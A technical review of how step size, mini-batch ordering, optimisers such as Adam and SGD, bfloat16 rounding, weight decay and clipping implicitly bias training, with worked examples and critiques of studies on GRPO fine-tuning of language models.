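Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Test accuracy was highest at a step size of $2^{-6}$, sixteen times the step size that gave the highest training accuracy. They then fixed the step size at $2^{-9}$, where the implicit penalty is weak, and added the penalty to the loss explicitly with an adjustable coefficient. Test accuracy rose, and the best coefficient was again $2^{-6}$. With that penalty in the loss, the same step size, $2^{-8}$, was best for both training and test accuracy. Different batch sizes also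 gave similar test accuracy when the ratio of step size to batch size was held fixed, as long as the batches were not too large.

Another explanation for the benefit of small batches is that their noise perturbs the parameters. To distinguish this effect from that of the implicit penalty, Smith and colleagues took $n$ small steps on each mini-batch before moving to the next. To first order, this injects the same noise as one step $n$ times as large, but the implicit penalty depends on the size of the small step. Although the $n=16$ run made sixteen times as many updates as the $n=1$ run, its best test accuracy was 88.8% rather than 93.5%, a drop that noise strength alone doesn't explain.

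These experiments support the formula even where $mh$ is too large for the derivation to be reliable. The derivation assumes that $mh$ is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, batches of 32 and a step size of $2^{-6}$, $mh$ is about 24. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) partly relaxes this restriction by allowing large curvature. In that analysis, the variance penalty keeps its strength along nearly flat directions but mostly disappears along sharply curved ones.

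Experiments in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* remove the variance penalty by summing the gradients of all the mini-batches and taking one step. On a large dataset of linked products, taking one step per mini-batch instead raised test accuracy from 70.94% to 77.70% under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, accuracy rose from 83.01% to 83.15%, within the margin of error. One step per mini-batch also means more steps per epoch, so even the larger gain may not come entirely from the variance penalty. The small effect under Adam matters because most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam.

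### Fresh, shuffled and repeated samples

In reward-based fine-tuning, the policy keeps producing new responses, so the argument for a fixed dataset may not apply. The comparison below is an original derivation and not a published result, although published work agrees with parts of it. Take two steps, with sampled gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$:

$$\theta_2 = \theta - h(g_1+g_2) + h^2H_2g_1 + O(h^3).$$

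If either mini-batch is equally likely to come first, the last term averages $\frac{h^2}{2}\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[g_1\cdot g_2]$, where the gradient is taken with the sampled data held fixed. Now write $g_1 = g + e_1$ and $g_2 = g + e_2$, with errors that average to zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[g_1\cdot g_2] = \|g\|^2 + \mathbb{E}[e_1\cdot e_2].$$

At this order, noise changes the average step only if successive errors are correlated. If the two mini-batches are halves of a fixed set, their errors around the full set's gradient are exactly opposite. The errors are independent if the mini-batches are fresh samples, and identical if the code uses the same mini-batch twice.

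A one-parameter example shows all three cases. The loss on a mini-batch is $a\theta^2/2$, where $a$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, so each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - 0.1a$. In the table, $s^2$ is the mean squared error of a mini-batch gradient, which is $0.25\,\theta^2$ here.

| Second mini-batch | Average of $e_1\cdot e_2$ | Average $\theta$ after two steps | Push from the noise |
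|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of a fixed set | $-s^2$ | 0.8075 | Towards lower variance |
| Fresh sample | 0 | 0.8100 | None |
| Same mini-batch again | $+s^2$ | 0.8125 | Towards higher variance |

In the fresh case, a policy's first step changes the distribution that the second sample is drawn from. The plain policy gradient is still correct on average for the updated policy, so the average second step is $h\nabla J$ at the new parameters. Averaging this over the first step gives $h\nabla J + h^2\nabla^2J\,\nabla J$. The gradient-norm penalty remains, and the variance part drops out.

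This agrees with the supervised result in Li, Tai and E's *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015). For independently drawn examples, their continuous model of training has a drift (average direction) of $-\nabla(L + \frac{h}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2)$. The noise appears only as diffusion, which spreads runs randomly around the average path. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that adding diffusion without correcting the drift generally gives no higher order of accuracy than plain gradient flow.

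Li and colleagues illustrate diffusion with two training examples whose losses are $(x-1)^2 - 1$ and $(x+1)^2 - 1$, which average to $x^2$. With a step size of 0.005 and random draws, $x$ falls from 1 towards 0 for about 260 steps and then jitters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Shuffling the two examples instead makes their errors nearly cancel within each epoch, and a direct calculation gives a standard deviation of only about 0.0005 at the end of an epoch. The gradient variance is the same everywhere in this example, so a variance penalty has no effect on the shuffled version.

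Diffusion can still shift the average position of the runs over long training, because once they have spread out, the average of their gradients usually differs from the gradient at their average position. This effect depends on how the curvature changes across the region the runs cover, and it isn't a simple penalty on variance.

Real runs mix the three cases. Suppose the code samples a large set of responses, splits it into mini-batches and takes one step on each. The shuffling argument applies within that set. Compared with gradient flow on the set's loss, the steps favour parameters at which its mini-batches have similar gradients. But each round uses a new set. Averaged over all the sets the policy could have produced, two mini-batches from one set are two independent samples, and the variance push cancels. In the toy example, a random pair contains one of each curvature only half the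 time, and the other pairs bring the average back to exactly 0.81. For a policy, the cancellation assumes no clipping, probability ratios for whole responses, and mini-batches that keep each prompt's responses together, because GRPO's group mean makes their advantages depend on one another.

If the code trains on the same responses a second time, later steps repeat earlier errors, and the push towards higher variance begins to appear. This is a form of overfitting, because the policy keeps adjusting to chance features of the sampled responses.

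Training code often shuffles a fixed list of prompts and works through it repeatedly. Training then penalises variance between the prompts' true gradients, as in supervised learning, but not the noise from sampling fresh responses. A developer who uses the total gradient variance of a GRPO run in Smith and colleagues' formula will therefore overestimate the penalty.

### Alternating good and bad responses

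GRPO code normally sums the gradients from good responses (those with positive advantages) and bad ones, then takes one step. Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, asked what changes if the code takes a separate step for each group.

Let $L^+$ be the loss that falls as good responses become more likely and $L^-$ the loss that falls as bad ones become less likely, with gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$. A combined step moves the parameters by $-h(g^+ + g^-)$. By the two-step expansion above, separate steps in random order add, on average,

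$$+\frac{h^2}{2}\nabla(g^+\cdot g^-).$$

The plus sign means that alternating updates push towards a larger inner product. Shigida and Yu get a term of the same sign for a longer sequence of alternating mini-batches, alongside the norm and variance terms. Their term shrinks relative to the norm term as the number of responses per update grows, but they argue that this number rarely exceeds 32. If the code always takes the good step first, the extra term is $h^2H^-g^+$, where $H^-$ is the Hessian of $L^-$. This term is generally not the gradient of any function, so the fixed order creates a bias but no implicit objective.

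A good and a bad answer to the same arithmetic problem may share most of their words, so lowering the probability of the bad one can also lower that of the good one. Shigida and Yu suggest that a larger $g^+\cdot g^-$ should reduce this interference, because the same change in parameters then helps both to raise the probability of the good answer and to lower that of the bad one.

But the inner product can also grow because the gradients get longer, as Rosca and Deisenroth point out for successive steps in general. For example, if the two-answer policy from the previous section gets one good and one bad response per round with equal weights, then $g^+ = -(1-p)$ and $g^- = -p$, so their product is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Once the policy is right more than half the time, the extra term pushes it back towards 0.5. With $h=1$ on the logit, this push is at most 4.8% of the combined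 step, so the policy still learns, but slightly more slowly.

For a first test, Shigida and Yu fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote the good solutions, and Shigida and Yu made the bad ones by introducing errors into step-by-step solutions. Training soon diverged with combined updates but not with alternating ones. The inner product fell in both runs, but more slowly with alternating updates, which is the direction their formula predicts.

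This is weak evidence that the extra term prevented the divergence. It comes from an unfinished blog post, and the test didn't use reinforcement learning. The model learned only from prepared good and bad solutions, not from its own scored responses. The derivation is for plain gradient steps, but both runs used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Shigida and Yu also acknowledge that they mistakenly set the alternating run's step size to 0.5 times that of the combined run, instead of about 0.71 times, and smaller steps alone could delay divergence. A fairer test would match the step sizes, sample the bad responses from the current policy and repeat the comparison with plain gradient steps.

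### How a policy can lock onto a poor answer

An average can hide what happens in individual runs, especially in reinforcement learning, where a policy's mistakes change what it samples next. Researchers study this with bandits, problems where each action brings a reward and has no further consequences. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-action bandit, which amounts to the same two-answer policy, with $p$ again the probability of the right answer.

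They trained it with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to compensate for how little a logit affects probabilities near 0 and 1. Here it divides the usual update by $p(1-p)$. With a baseline $b$, one sampled response changes the logit by

$$\frac{h(1-b)}{p}\ \text{ if it is right,} \qquad \frac{hb}{1-p}\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

Weighting each change by its probability gives an average of $h(1-b) + hb = h$. The average step is always towards the right answer, and the baseline has no effect on it.

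With $b = -1$, $h = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, a right answer raises the logit by 2, but a wrong one lowers it by 1, because a reward of 0 is still above the baseline of −1. Three wrong answers in a row bring $p$ down to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09. Each wrong answer makes the next more likely, and the logit steps never shrink below 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities along an unbroken run of wrong answers gives about a 24% chance that the policy never samples the right answer.

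With a baseline of $b = 0.5$ and the same starting policy, sampling either answer raises the correct answer's logit by 0.5. A wrong answer now scores below the baseline, so the policy moves away from it.

Chung and colleagues ran the $b=-1$ case 100 times at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs got stuck on the wrong answer. The failure becomes more common as the step size grows, as expected of a finite-step effect, even though it does not appear in the average update.

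Baselines are usually chosen to reduce variance, but they also affect lock-in in ways that variance doesn't explain. Chung and colleagues showed this in a bandit with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action only about 0.6% of the time. They compared two baselines that gave the same variance, one above the minimum-variance baseline and the other an equal distance below it. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best action. The minimum-variance baseline also failed sometimes, because it could fall below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then reinforced it. They proved that such failures have positive probability, and that a baseline with more variance reaches the best action with certainty in the same bandit.

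A similar pattern appeared in a small maze with several goals, where the policy had to make a sequence of moves. Low baselines made the policy settle early, and with the lowest baseline it got stuck without reaching any goal.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general test. The test is how fast the total probability of all the other actions falls when the policy happens to sample the same poor action every time. If it falls exponentially, as under the natural policy gradient without a baseline, the policy may sample the poor action forever. If it falls only in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ steps, as under the plain policy gradient, the policy will eventually sample another action, because the sum of $1/n$ over all steps is infinite.

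Mei and colleagues proved, assuming noiseless rewards, that in a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which action is best, any algorithm that sometimes converges faster than $1/n$ must also sometimes fail to find the best action. They offer this as a reason why the results of PPO, which derives from the natural policy gradient, vary so much between random seeds, and they suggest running several seeds and keeping the best.

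*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient finds the best action with certainty, even with noisy rewards, if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward and the step size is suitably controlled. The variance remains unbounded with this baseline, so the benefit must come from less aggressive updates.

GRPO's group mean estimates that baseline, and most language-model training doesn't use the natural gradient, so permanent lock-in is less of a concern than these bandit results might suggest. A long stall is more likely. Chung and colleagues found that with a negative baseline, the plain policy gradient could also stay near a poor answer for a long time, although it is certain to escape eventually.

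In the earlier example, three responses have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5. About 92% of groups of eight contain no copy of the best response. In most of those, the mediocre response scores above the group mean and gains probability. Once groups contain only the mediocre response, every advantage is zero and the updates stop, whereas a baseline below 0.5 would keep reinforcing it. If the best response does appear among seven mediocre ones, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, which strongly reinforces it. But if its probability has dropped to 0.001, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

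For bandits, Chung and colleagues proved that sampling from a separate distribution, and correcting the gradient accordingly, removes the problem for any bounded baseline. This distribution must keep giving every action enough probability. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so a developer can only make sure that plausible alternatives keep appearing, for example by sampling larger groups or adding responses from another model.

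## What Adam, momentum and rounding change

The modified losses in the previous two sections describe an optimiser that moves the parameters along the gradient, exact or sampled. Most reward-based fine-tuning uses Adam or AdamW, whose steps generally point in a different direction. For each parameter $j$ with gradient $g_j$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

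$$m_j \leftarrow \beta m_j + (1-\beta)\,g_j, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \rho v_j + (1-\rho)\,g_j^2.$$

It then takes the step

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - h\,\frac{\hat m_j}{\sqrt{\hat v_j + \varepsilon}}.$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Common settings are $\beta = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.999$.

Under Adam, a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about $h$ per step, whether that gradient is large or small. This changes which solution training reaches. Suppose a model must satisfy $3\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 4$, with squared error as the loss and both parameters starting at zero. The gradient for $\theta_1$ is always three times the gradient for $\theta_2$, so gradient descent ends at (1.2, 0.4). Adam cancels the factor of three and moves towards (1, 1). Both solutions fit perfectly, and smaller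 steps don't bring them closer together. But on a new input for which the model computes $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2$, gradient descent's solution predicts 2.4 and Adam's predicts 4.

### Momentum and old gradients

Adam's average $m$ is a form of momentum, which is easier to analyse without the division. Heavy-ball momentum adds up past gradients with shrinking weights and steps along the total:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + \nabla L, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - hm.$$

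With $\beta = 0.9$, the weights on the current and past gradients add up to 10, so a steady gradient moves the parameters by $10h\nabla L$ per step. These gradients are nine steps old on average, so they come from about $90h\nabla L$ back up the slope. The gradient there differs from the current one by about $90hH\nabla L$, which is the gradient of $45h\|\nabla L\|^2$. Momentum therefore strengthens the gradient-norm penalty because it uses old gradients.

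Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, derive this memory term for a wide class of optimisers by rewriting each past position in terms of the current one. For heavy-ball momentum its coefficient is $h\beta/2(1-\beta)^2$. The ordinary finite-step penalty, for an effective step size of $h/(1-\beta)$, adds another $2.5h$ when $\beta = 0.9$. Together they give the modified loss that Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*:

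$$\tilde L = L + \frac{h}{4}\,\frac{1+\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

Compared with plain gradient descent at the same effective step size, the penalty is $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ times as strong, or 19 times for $\beta = 0.9$.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on the two-parameter product model from Barrett and Dherin's experiment. At an effective step size of 0.01, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.9 gave solutions with smaller and smaller weights, as the formula predicts. They then trained four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at an effective step size of 0.1, and the largest $\beta$ they tried, 0.8, almost always gave the best test accuracy. For example, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.7% at $\beta = 0.3$ to 82.4% at $\beta = 0.8$. However, the accuracy at $\beta = 0.3$ had a standard deviation of 9.3 points, so some of the gain may come from steadier training.

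For shuffled mini-batches, Cattaneo and Shigida find that momentum also adds a penalty on gradient variance. Like the variance penalty without momentum, this one shouldn't carry over to fresh responses from the policy.

### Why Adam's correction usually has the opposite sign

Adam has two memories of different lengths. With the usual settings, the gradients in $m$ are nine steps old on average, while the squared gradients in $v$ are 999 steps old. Suppose gradients are exact and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, so that each parameter moves by $h$ per step in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign. A gradient from $k$ steps ago was then $g_j + kh c_j$, where $c_j$ is the $j$th component of the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of all gradient components. Putting the two average ages into Adam's ratio gives

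$$\frac{g_j + 9hc_j}{|g_j + 999hc_j|} \approx \frac{g_j - 990hc_j}{|g_j|}.$$

Adam behaves as though the loss were $L - 990h\|\nabla L\|_1$. The minus sign means Adam resists reductions in the size of the gradient. Where a parameter's gradient has been shrinking, $v$ still contains the larger old values, so the step is shorter than the current gradient alone would make it.

The full result, in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, by Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, keeps $\varepsilon$ and replaces the ordinary one-norm with a perturbed one, $\|u\|_{1,\varepsilon} = \sum_i \sqrt{u_i^2 + \varepsilon}$. After enough steps for the starting values to fade, the correction to $g_j$ is

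$$\frac{h}{2}\left[\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{g_j^2}{g_j^2+\varepsilon}\right]\nabla_j\|\nabla L\|_{1,\varepsilon}.$$

A positive bracket penalises the norm, and a negative one impedes its reduction. When $g_j^2$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, as it usually is for most of training, the sign depends on whether $\beta$ or $\rho$ gives the longer memory. Developers nearly always set $\rho$ above $\beta$, so the correction usually impedes reduction of the norm. When $g_j^2$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the second term disappears and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum, which penalises the squared gradient norm. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.999$, the bracket becomes positive only once $|g_j|$ falls below about a tenth of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This can happen late in training, when a model nearly fits its data.

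The experiments support the direction of the effect. In a two-parameter model, raising $\beta$ moved Adam's path towards smaller gradients and raising $\rho$ moved it towards larger ones. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida also trained a ResNet-50, simple convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Increasing $\rho$ raised the perturbed norm and lowered test accuracy, and increasing $\beta$ had the opposite effect. They call this evidence preliminary. They avoided settings where the loss spikes, because a smooth flow is unlikely to describe such runs. Their error bound also becomes useless as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. They note that Adam often generalises better than plain gradient descent on transformers, which their theory doesn't fully explain.

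Cattaneo and Shigida derive the same coefficient for AdamW with their more general method. They find almost no such term for Lion, an optimiser that steps by the sign of an averaged gradient, and suggest that this partly explains Lion's good reported test results. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses heavy-ball momentum in more detail and proposes applying the same techniques to Adam.

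### Four optimisers under GRPO

The most direct evidence on reward-based fine-tuning comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues' *Do We Need Adam?* (2026). They trained three language models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems for about 270 steps, changing only the optimiser and its settings. AdamW combines momentum with division by a running estimate of gradient size. RMSProp uses only the division, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum uses only the momentum, and plain SGD uses neither.

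The table gives average scores over six benchmarks at response limits of about 3,000 and 8,000 tokens. The last two columns describe how training changed Qwen3-8B. Update rank is the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the squared size of a weight matrix's change, apparently expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A low value means a few directions make up most of the change.

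| Optimiser | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Weights unchanged | Update rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 55.6 / 69.5 | 46.0 / 58.2 | 29.2 / 27.6 | 91.30% | 88.48 |
| SGD | 55.8 / 70.0 | 48.6 / 56.8 | 29.4 / 29.6 | 99.99% | 26.11 |
| SGD with momentum | 47.1 / 67.3 | 48.9 / 57.7 | 27.4 / 27.9 | 99.99% | 25.92 |
| RMSProp | 57.5 / 71.1 | 46.8 / 59.0 | 29.5 / 28.4 | 86.47% | 84.97 |

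SGD closely matched AdamW, although researchers have long considered SGD unsuitable for training large transformers. It also performed comparably under PPO and in a 500-step run on puzzle-like tasks that grow harder during training. On coding problems, Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt success rate was on average 8.7 percentage points higher with SGD than with AdamW.

Small differences in the table mean little. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. These two benchmarks account for the whole drop to 47.1 for SGD with momentum, which had a slightly higher total than plain SGD on the other four. AdamW ran at a single step size of one millionth, while the other optimisers used step sizes chosen from a sweep. The table also omits scores from before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much training contributed to each score.

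SGD needed a far larger nominal step size, 0.1. On Qwen3-8B, it worked at step sizes of 0.1 and 1, learned too little at 0.01, and crashed at 10. If the crash at 10 was ordinary instability, the largest curvature was above 0.2, and the stable run at 1 suggests it was below 2. For curvature in that range, the earlier bound on how much the plain gradient-norm penalty changes the gradient would be between 1% and 10% at a step size of 0.1. But noisy updates could also have caused the crash, so this range is only a rough guide.

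Mukherjee and colleagues also examined why Adam's extra features made so little difference. At step 50 of a coding run, the cosine between Adam's accumulated momentum and the new gradient was −0.007, so the two were almost perpendicular. In supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the cosine was 0.997. The researchers attribute the difference to the changing policy, which alters both the data and the loss from step to step.

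Sampling noise could explain the nearly perpendicular gradients just as well as a change in the policy. When noise dominates, two estimates of the same gradient are nearly perpendicular in a space of hundreds of millions of parameters. A policy also can't change much in nine steps of about one millionth each. Computing several gradients from one frozen policy would distinguish the two explanations.

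Their argument that Adam's division by $\sqrt v$ matters less in reinforcement learning is weaker. The standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across parameters was about 22 times as high in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, but it would also fall if every gradient became smaller. The effect of the division depends on the ratios of $\sqrt v$ between parameters, and those remained large. In a GRPO run, Adam's effective step size, $h/(\sqrt v + \varepsilon)$, ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most parameters between 1 and 10.

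These measurements also show that Adam's exact-gradient formula describes such a run poorly. If successive gradients are mostly noise, $v$ measures the noise, and the average step is closer to the true gradient divided by the noise level than to the gradient's sign. After only 270 steps, the squared gradients in $v$ are about 128 steps old on average, compared with 999 in a long run, so even with exact gradients the resistance to smaller gradients would have only about an eighth of its full strength.

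Whether $\varepsilon$ was added before or after the square root is also worth checking. The effective step sizes imply that $\sqrt v$ was mostly between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, so an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ added after the square root is small by comparison. Added before the root, the same $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $v$ and makes the denominator about $10^{-4}$, which would turn Adam into something close to gradient descent with momentum. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida found that the position made no qualitative difference in their image experiments, but it could with gradients this small.

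### Same score, different behaviour?

Similar scores with such different weight changes show that the optimiser affects which solution training reaches. The models may still behave similarly outside the benchmarks, because networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' results, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes closest to testing the optimisers' effects outside mathematics, the only subject used in training. With the shorter response limit, Qwen3-1.7B scored 21.2% after AdamW and 31.8% after SGD. With the longer limit, it scored 38.4% and 40.4%. Most of the gap disappeared when the model could give longer answers, which suggests that the optimisers affected the length of its reasoning more than its knowledge of science. Qwen3-8B shows no comparable gap.

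Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse changes may help explain why reinforcement learning makes models forget less, but they test only benchmark performance, not honesty, refusals or the use of loopholes in a reward. The image experiments above are better evidence that an optimiser can change behaviour on new inputs, but they used supervised training and measured only accuracy. It is still unclear whether an optimiser has this effect in reward-based fine-tuning.

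### What rounding hides

Many training programs store or use weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.000061 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.01 gives a result that rounds back to the original value. If the program stores only the bfloat16 number, a million such additions have no effect. Steps of that size cannot change any weight larger than about 0.0005.

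Programs usually avoid this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of every weight, where small additions accumulate, and rounding only the copy that the model computes with. The rounded weight stays the same until the master copy has moved more than half the gap to the next value, which takes 31 steps in the same direction. After 270 steps of random sign, a weight has typically drifted by only about 0.000016, so its rounded value usually doesn't change.

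Rounding explains much of why SGD left 99.99% of weights unchanged. If most gradient components are below $10^{-6}$, as the AdamW measurements suggest, a step size of 0.1 moves a typical weight by less than $10^{-7}$ per step. Even 270 steps in the same direction would move it by less than 0.000027, too little to change a rounded weight of 0.01. AdamW divides by gradient size, which enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients, so more of their rounded values change. RMSProp also divides by gradient size, and it changed even more weights than AdamW.

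Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started the interest in sparse updates with *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared released models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they retrained only the weights that had changed and froze the rest, the models matched or beat the originals on nearly all their tests. They concluded that reinforcement learning works through a small subnetwork and that most other parameters receive no gradient.

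The retraining result is useful, but the conclusion about gradients doesn't follow. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. They also cite work in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of it without improving task performance. By 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues themselves accepted that gradients computed with unlimited precision would be very unlikely to be sparse.

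The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how the comparison is done. Both studies by Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are closer together than that, so this test misses some real changes. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to the weight, which is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast is still large, but many of the reinforcement-learning figures are lower than the earlier ones.

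### Do updates avoid the principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues argue that sparsity is a side effect of a bias in the direction of updates. They report that training with rule-checked rewards mostly preserves the principal directions of a weight matrix, which are the input directions it stretches most, while supervised fine-tuning changes them. In their explanation, each on-policy step can change the policy only a little, the geometry of the pretrained model steers the step towards directions of low curvature, and rounding then hides the smallest changes.

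One piece of evidence is that different runs tend to change the same weights. Across five runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, the overlap between the sets of changed weights in one attention matrix was 0.58, where independent choices would give 0.43. But all the runs started from the same weights and so had the same rounding thresholds. Small weights need much smaller updates than large ones before their rounded values change, so the overlap would be somewhat above 0.43 even if the underlying updates were unrelated. A fairer baseline would compare only weights of similar size.

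The same problem affects the maps showing that updates avoid principal weights. Zhu and colleagues define principal weights as the positions with the largest entries in an approximation of the weight matrix built from its principal directions. Those positions tend to hold large weights, where rounding hides the most updates.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, while training only small, non-principal weights closely followed full training. Rotating the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs removed the overlap between runs. But rounding could also contribute to these results, because changes to large weights take longer to reach the rounded copy, and a rotation alters which weights are large. Their measurements of how far the principal directions rotate depend less on individual rounding thresholds, but training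 that changes the weights less will usually rotate these directions less. Comparing the 32-bit master copies at equal total change would address both concerns.

Even if the pattern remains after that comparison, it may not be an implicit term. Zhu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the pretrained model, so the exact gradient of the stated objective might also avoid the principal directions. The pattern could be attributed to the optimiser only if it were stronger in the actual updates than in that gradient.

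### Weight decay

AdamW also multiplies every weight by $1 - h\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ here is the weight-decay setting. Developers choose this setting explicitly but often omit it from the written objective. Leaving it out can mislead readers, because weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, whereas the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model.

With a step size of one millionth and $\lambda = 0.01$, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' AdamW measurements, weight decay shrinks a weight of 0.01 by only $10^{-10}$ per step, about ten thousand times less than a typical Adam step. Over a very long run, weight decay limits the size of individual weights, and Cattaneo and Shigida cite proofs that AdamW then solves an optimisation problem with such a limit. The limit is $1/\lambda$, the size at which the decay cancels a full Adam step. Here it would be 100, which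 would hardly affect a language model.

The setting becomes dangerous when a developer switches optimisers without changing it. Under SGD with a step size of 0.1, the same $\lambda$ removes 0.1% of every weight at each step. After 270 steps, each weight would shrink by about 24% if the reward gradients did nothing to restore it.

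## Clipping, entropy and training on random rewards

Clipping limits a probability ratio that is exactly 1 until the policy changes, so a run that takes only one update per batch of responses, as *DeepSeekMath*'s did, never clips. If the algorithm takes several updates per batch, the later ones can reach the limits. Smaller steps make this rarer and small enough steps prevent it, so clipping is a finite-step effect.

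For a token with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, PPO and GRPO maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range by the nearest limit, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops receiving a gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2. A token with a negative advantage stops receiving one once its ratio falls below 0.8. Pushes back towards the range always get through.

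The same range affects likely and unlikely tokens very differently. A token with probability 0.9 would reach the upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper clip never affects it or any other token that starts above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, so it can gain only 0.002 before its own gradient disappears, while the likely token can gain 0.1. The limit isn't a hard cap, since one large step can exceed it and updates to other tokens can raise a token's probability further.

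Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes a proposed remedy, "Clip-Higher", which raises the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more.

### How clipping moves entropy

The entropy of a policy's next-token distribution is $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. This is the average of $-\log\pi(a)$, which measures how surprising token $a$ is. Suppose an update multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\eta A(a)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To first order, $\pi(a)$ changes by $\eta\,\pi(a)$ times the difference between the token's advantage and the mean advantage. Putting this into $H$ gives

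$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi, A),$$

the formula that Cui and co-authors derived in 2025. Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. If a policy gives the right one of two answers with probability 0.9, and only that answer earns a reward, entropy falls by about $0.2\eta$. At probability 0.1 it rises by the same amount.

If a prompt has only one rewarded response, a policy maximises the stated objective by always giving that response. Falling entropy alone is therefore not a sign of an implicit term.

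The formula also predicts entropy changes in real runs poorly. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the rank correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy were generally small. The paper suggests the optimiser may explain this, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps. Measurement noise could also have weakened the correlations, since both quantities fluctuated a lot during training.

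Random rewards remove the covariance and leave clipping on its own. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy*, show that to first order the change in entropy is then proportional to

$$P_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H)\;-\;P_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H).$$

$P_{\text{low}}$ is the probability of picking a token whose ratio has dropped below the range, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average surprise of such tokens. $P_{\text{high}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the corresponding quantities for tokens whose ratio has risen above the range.

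When an unlikely token's probability has risen past the upper clipping limit, random rewards would push it up and down equally often, but clipping blocks the upward pushes. On average its probability falls and moves back to the likely tokens, so entropy falls. At the lower limit clipping blocks the downward pushes, so unlikely tokens that have fallen past it rise on average, and entropy rises.

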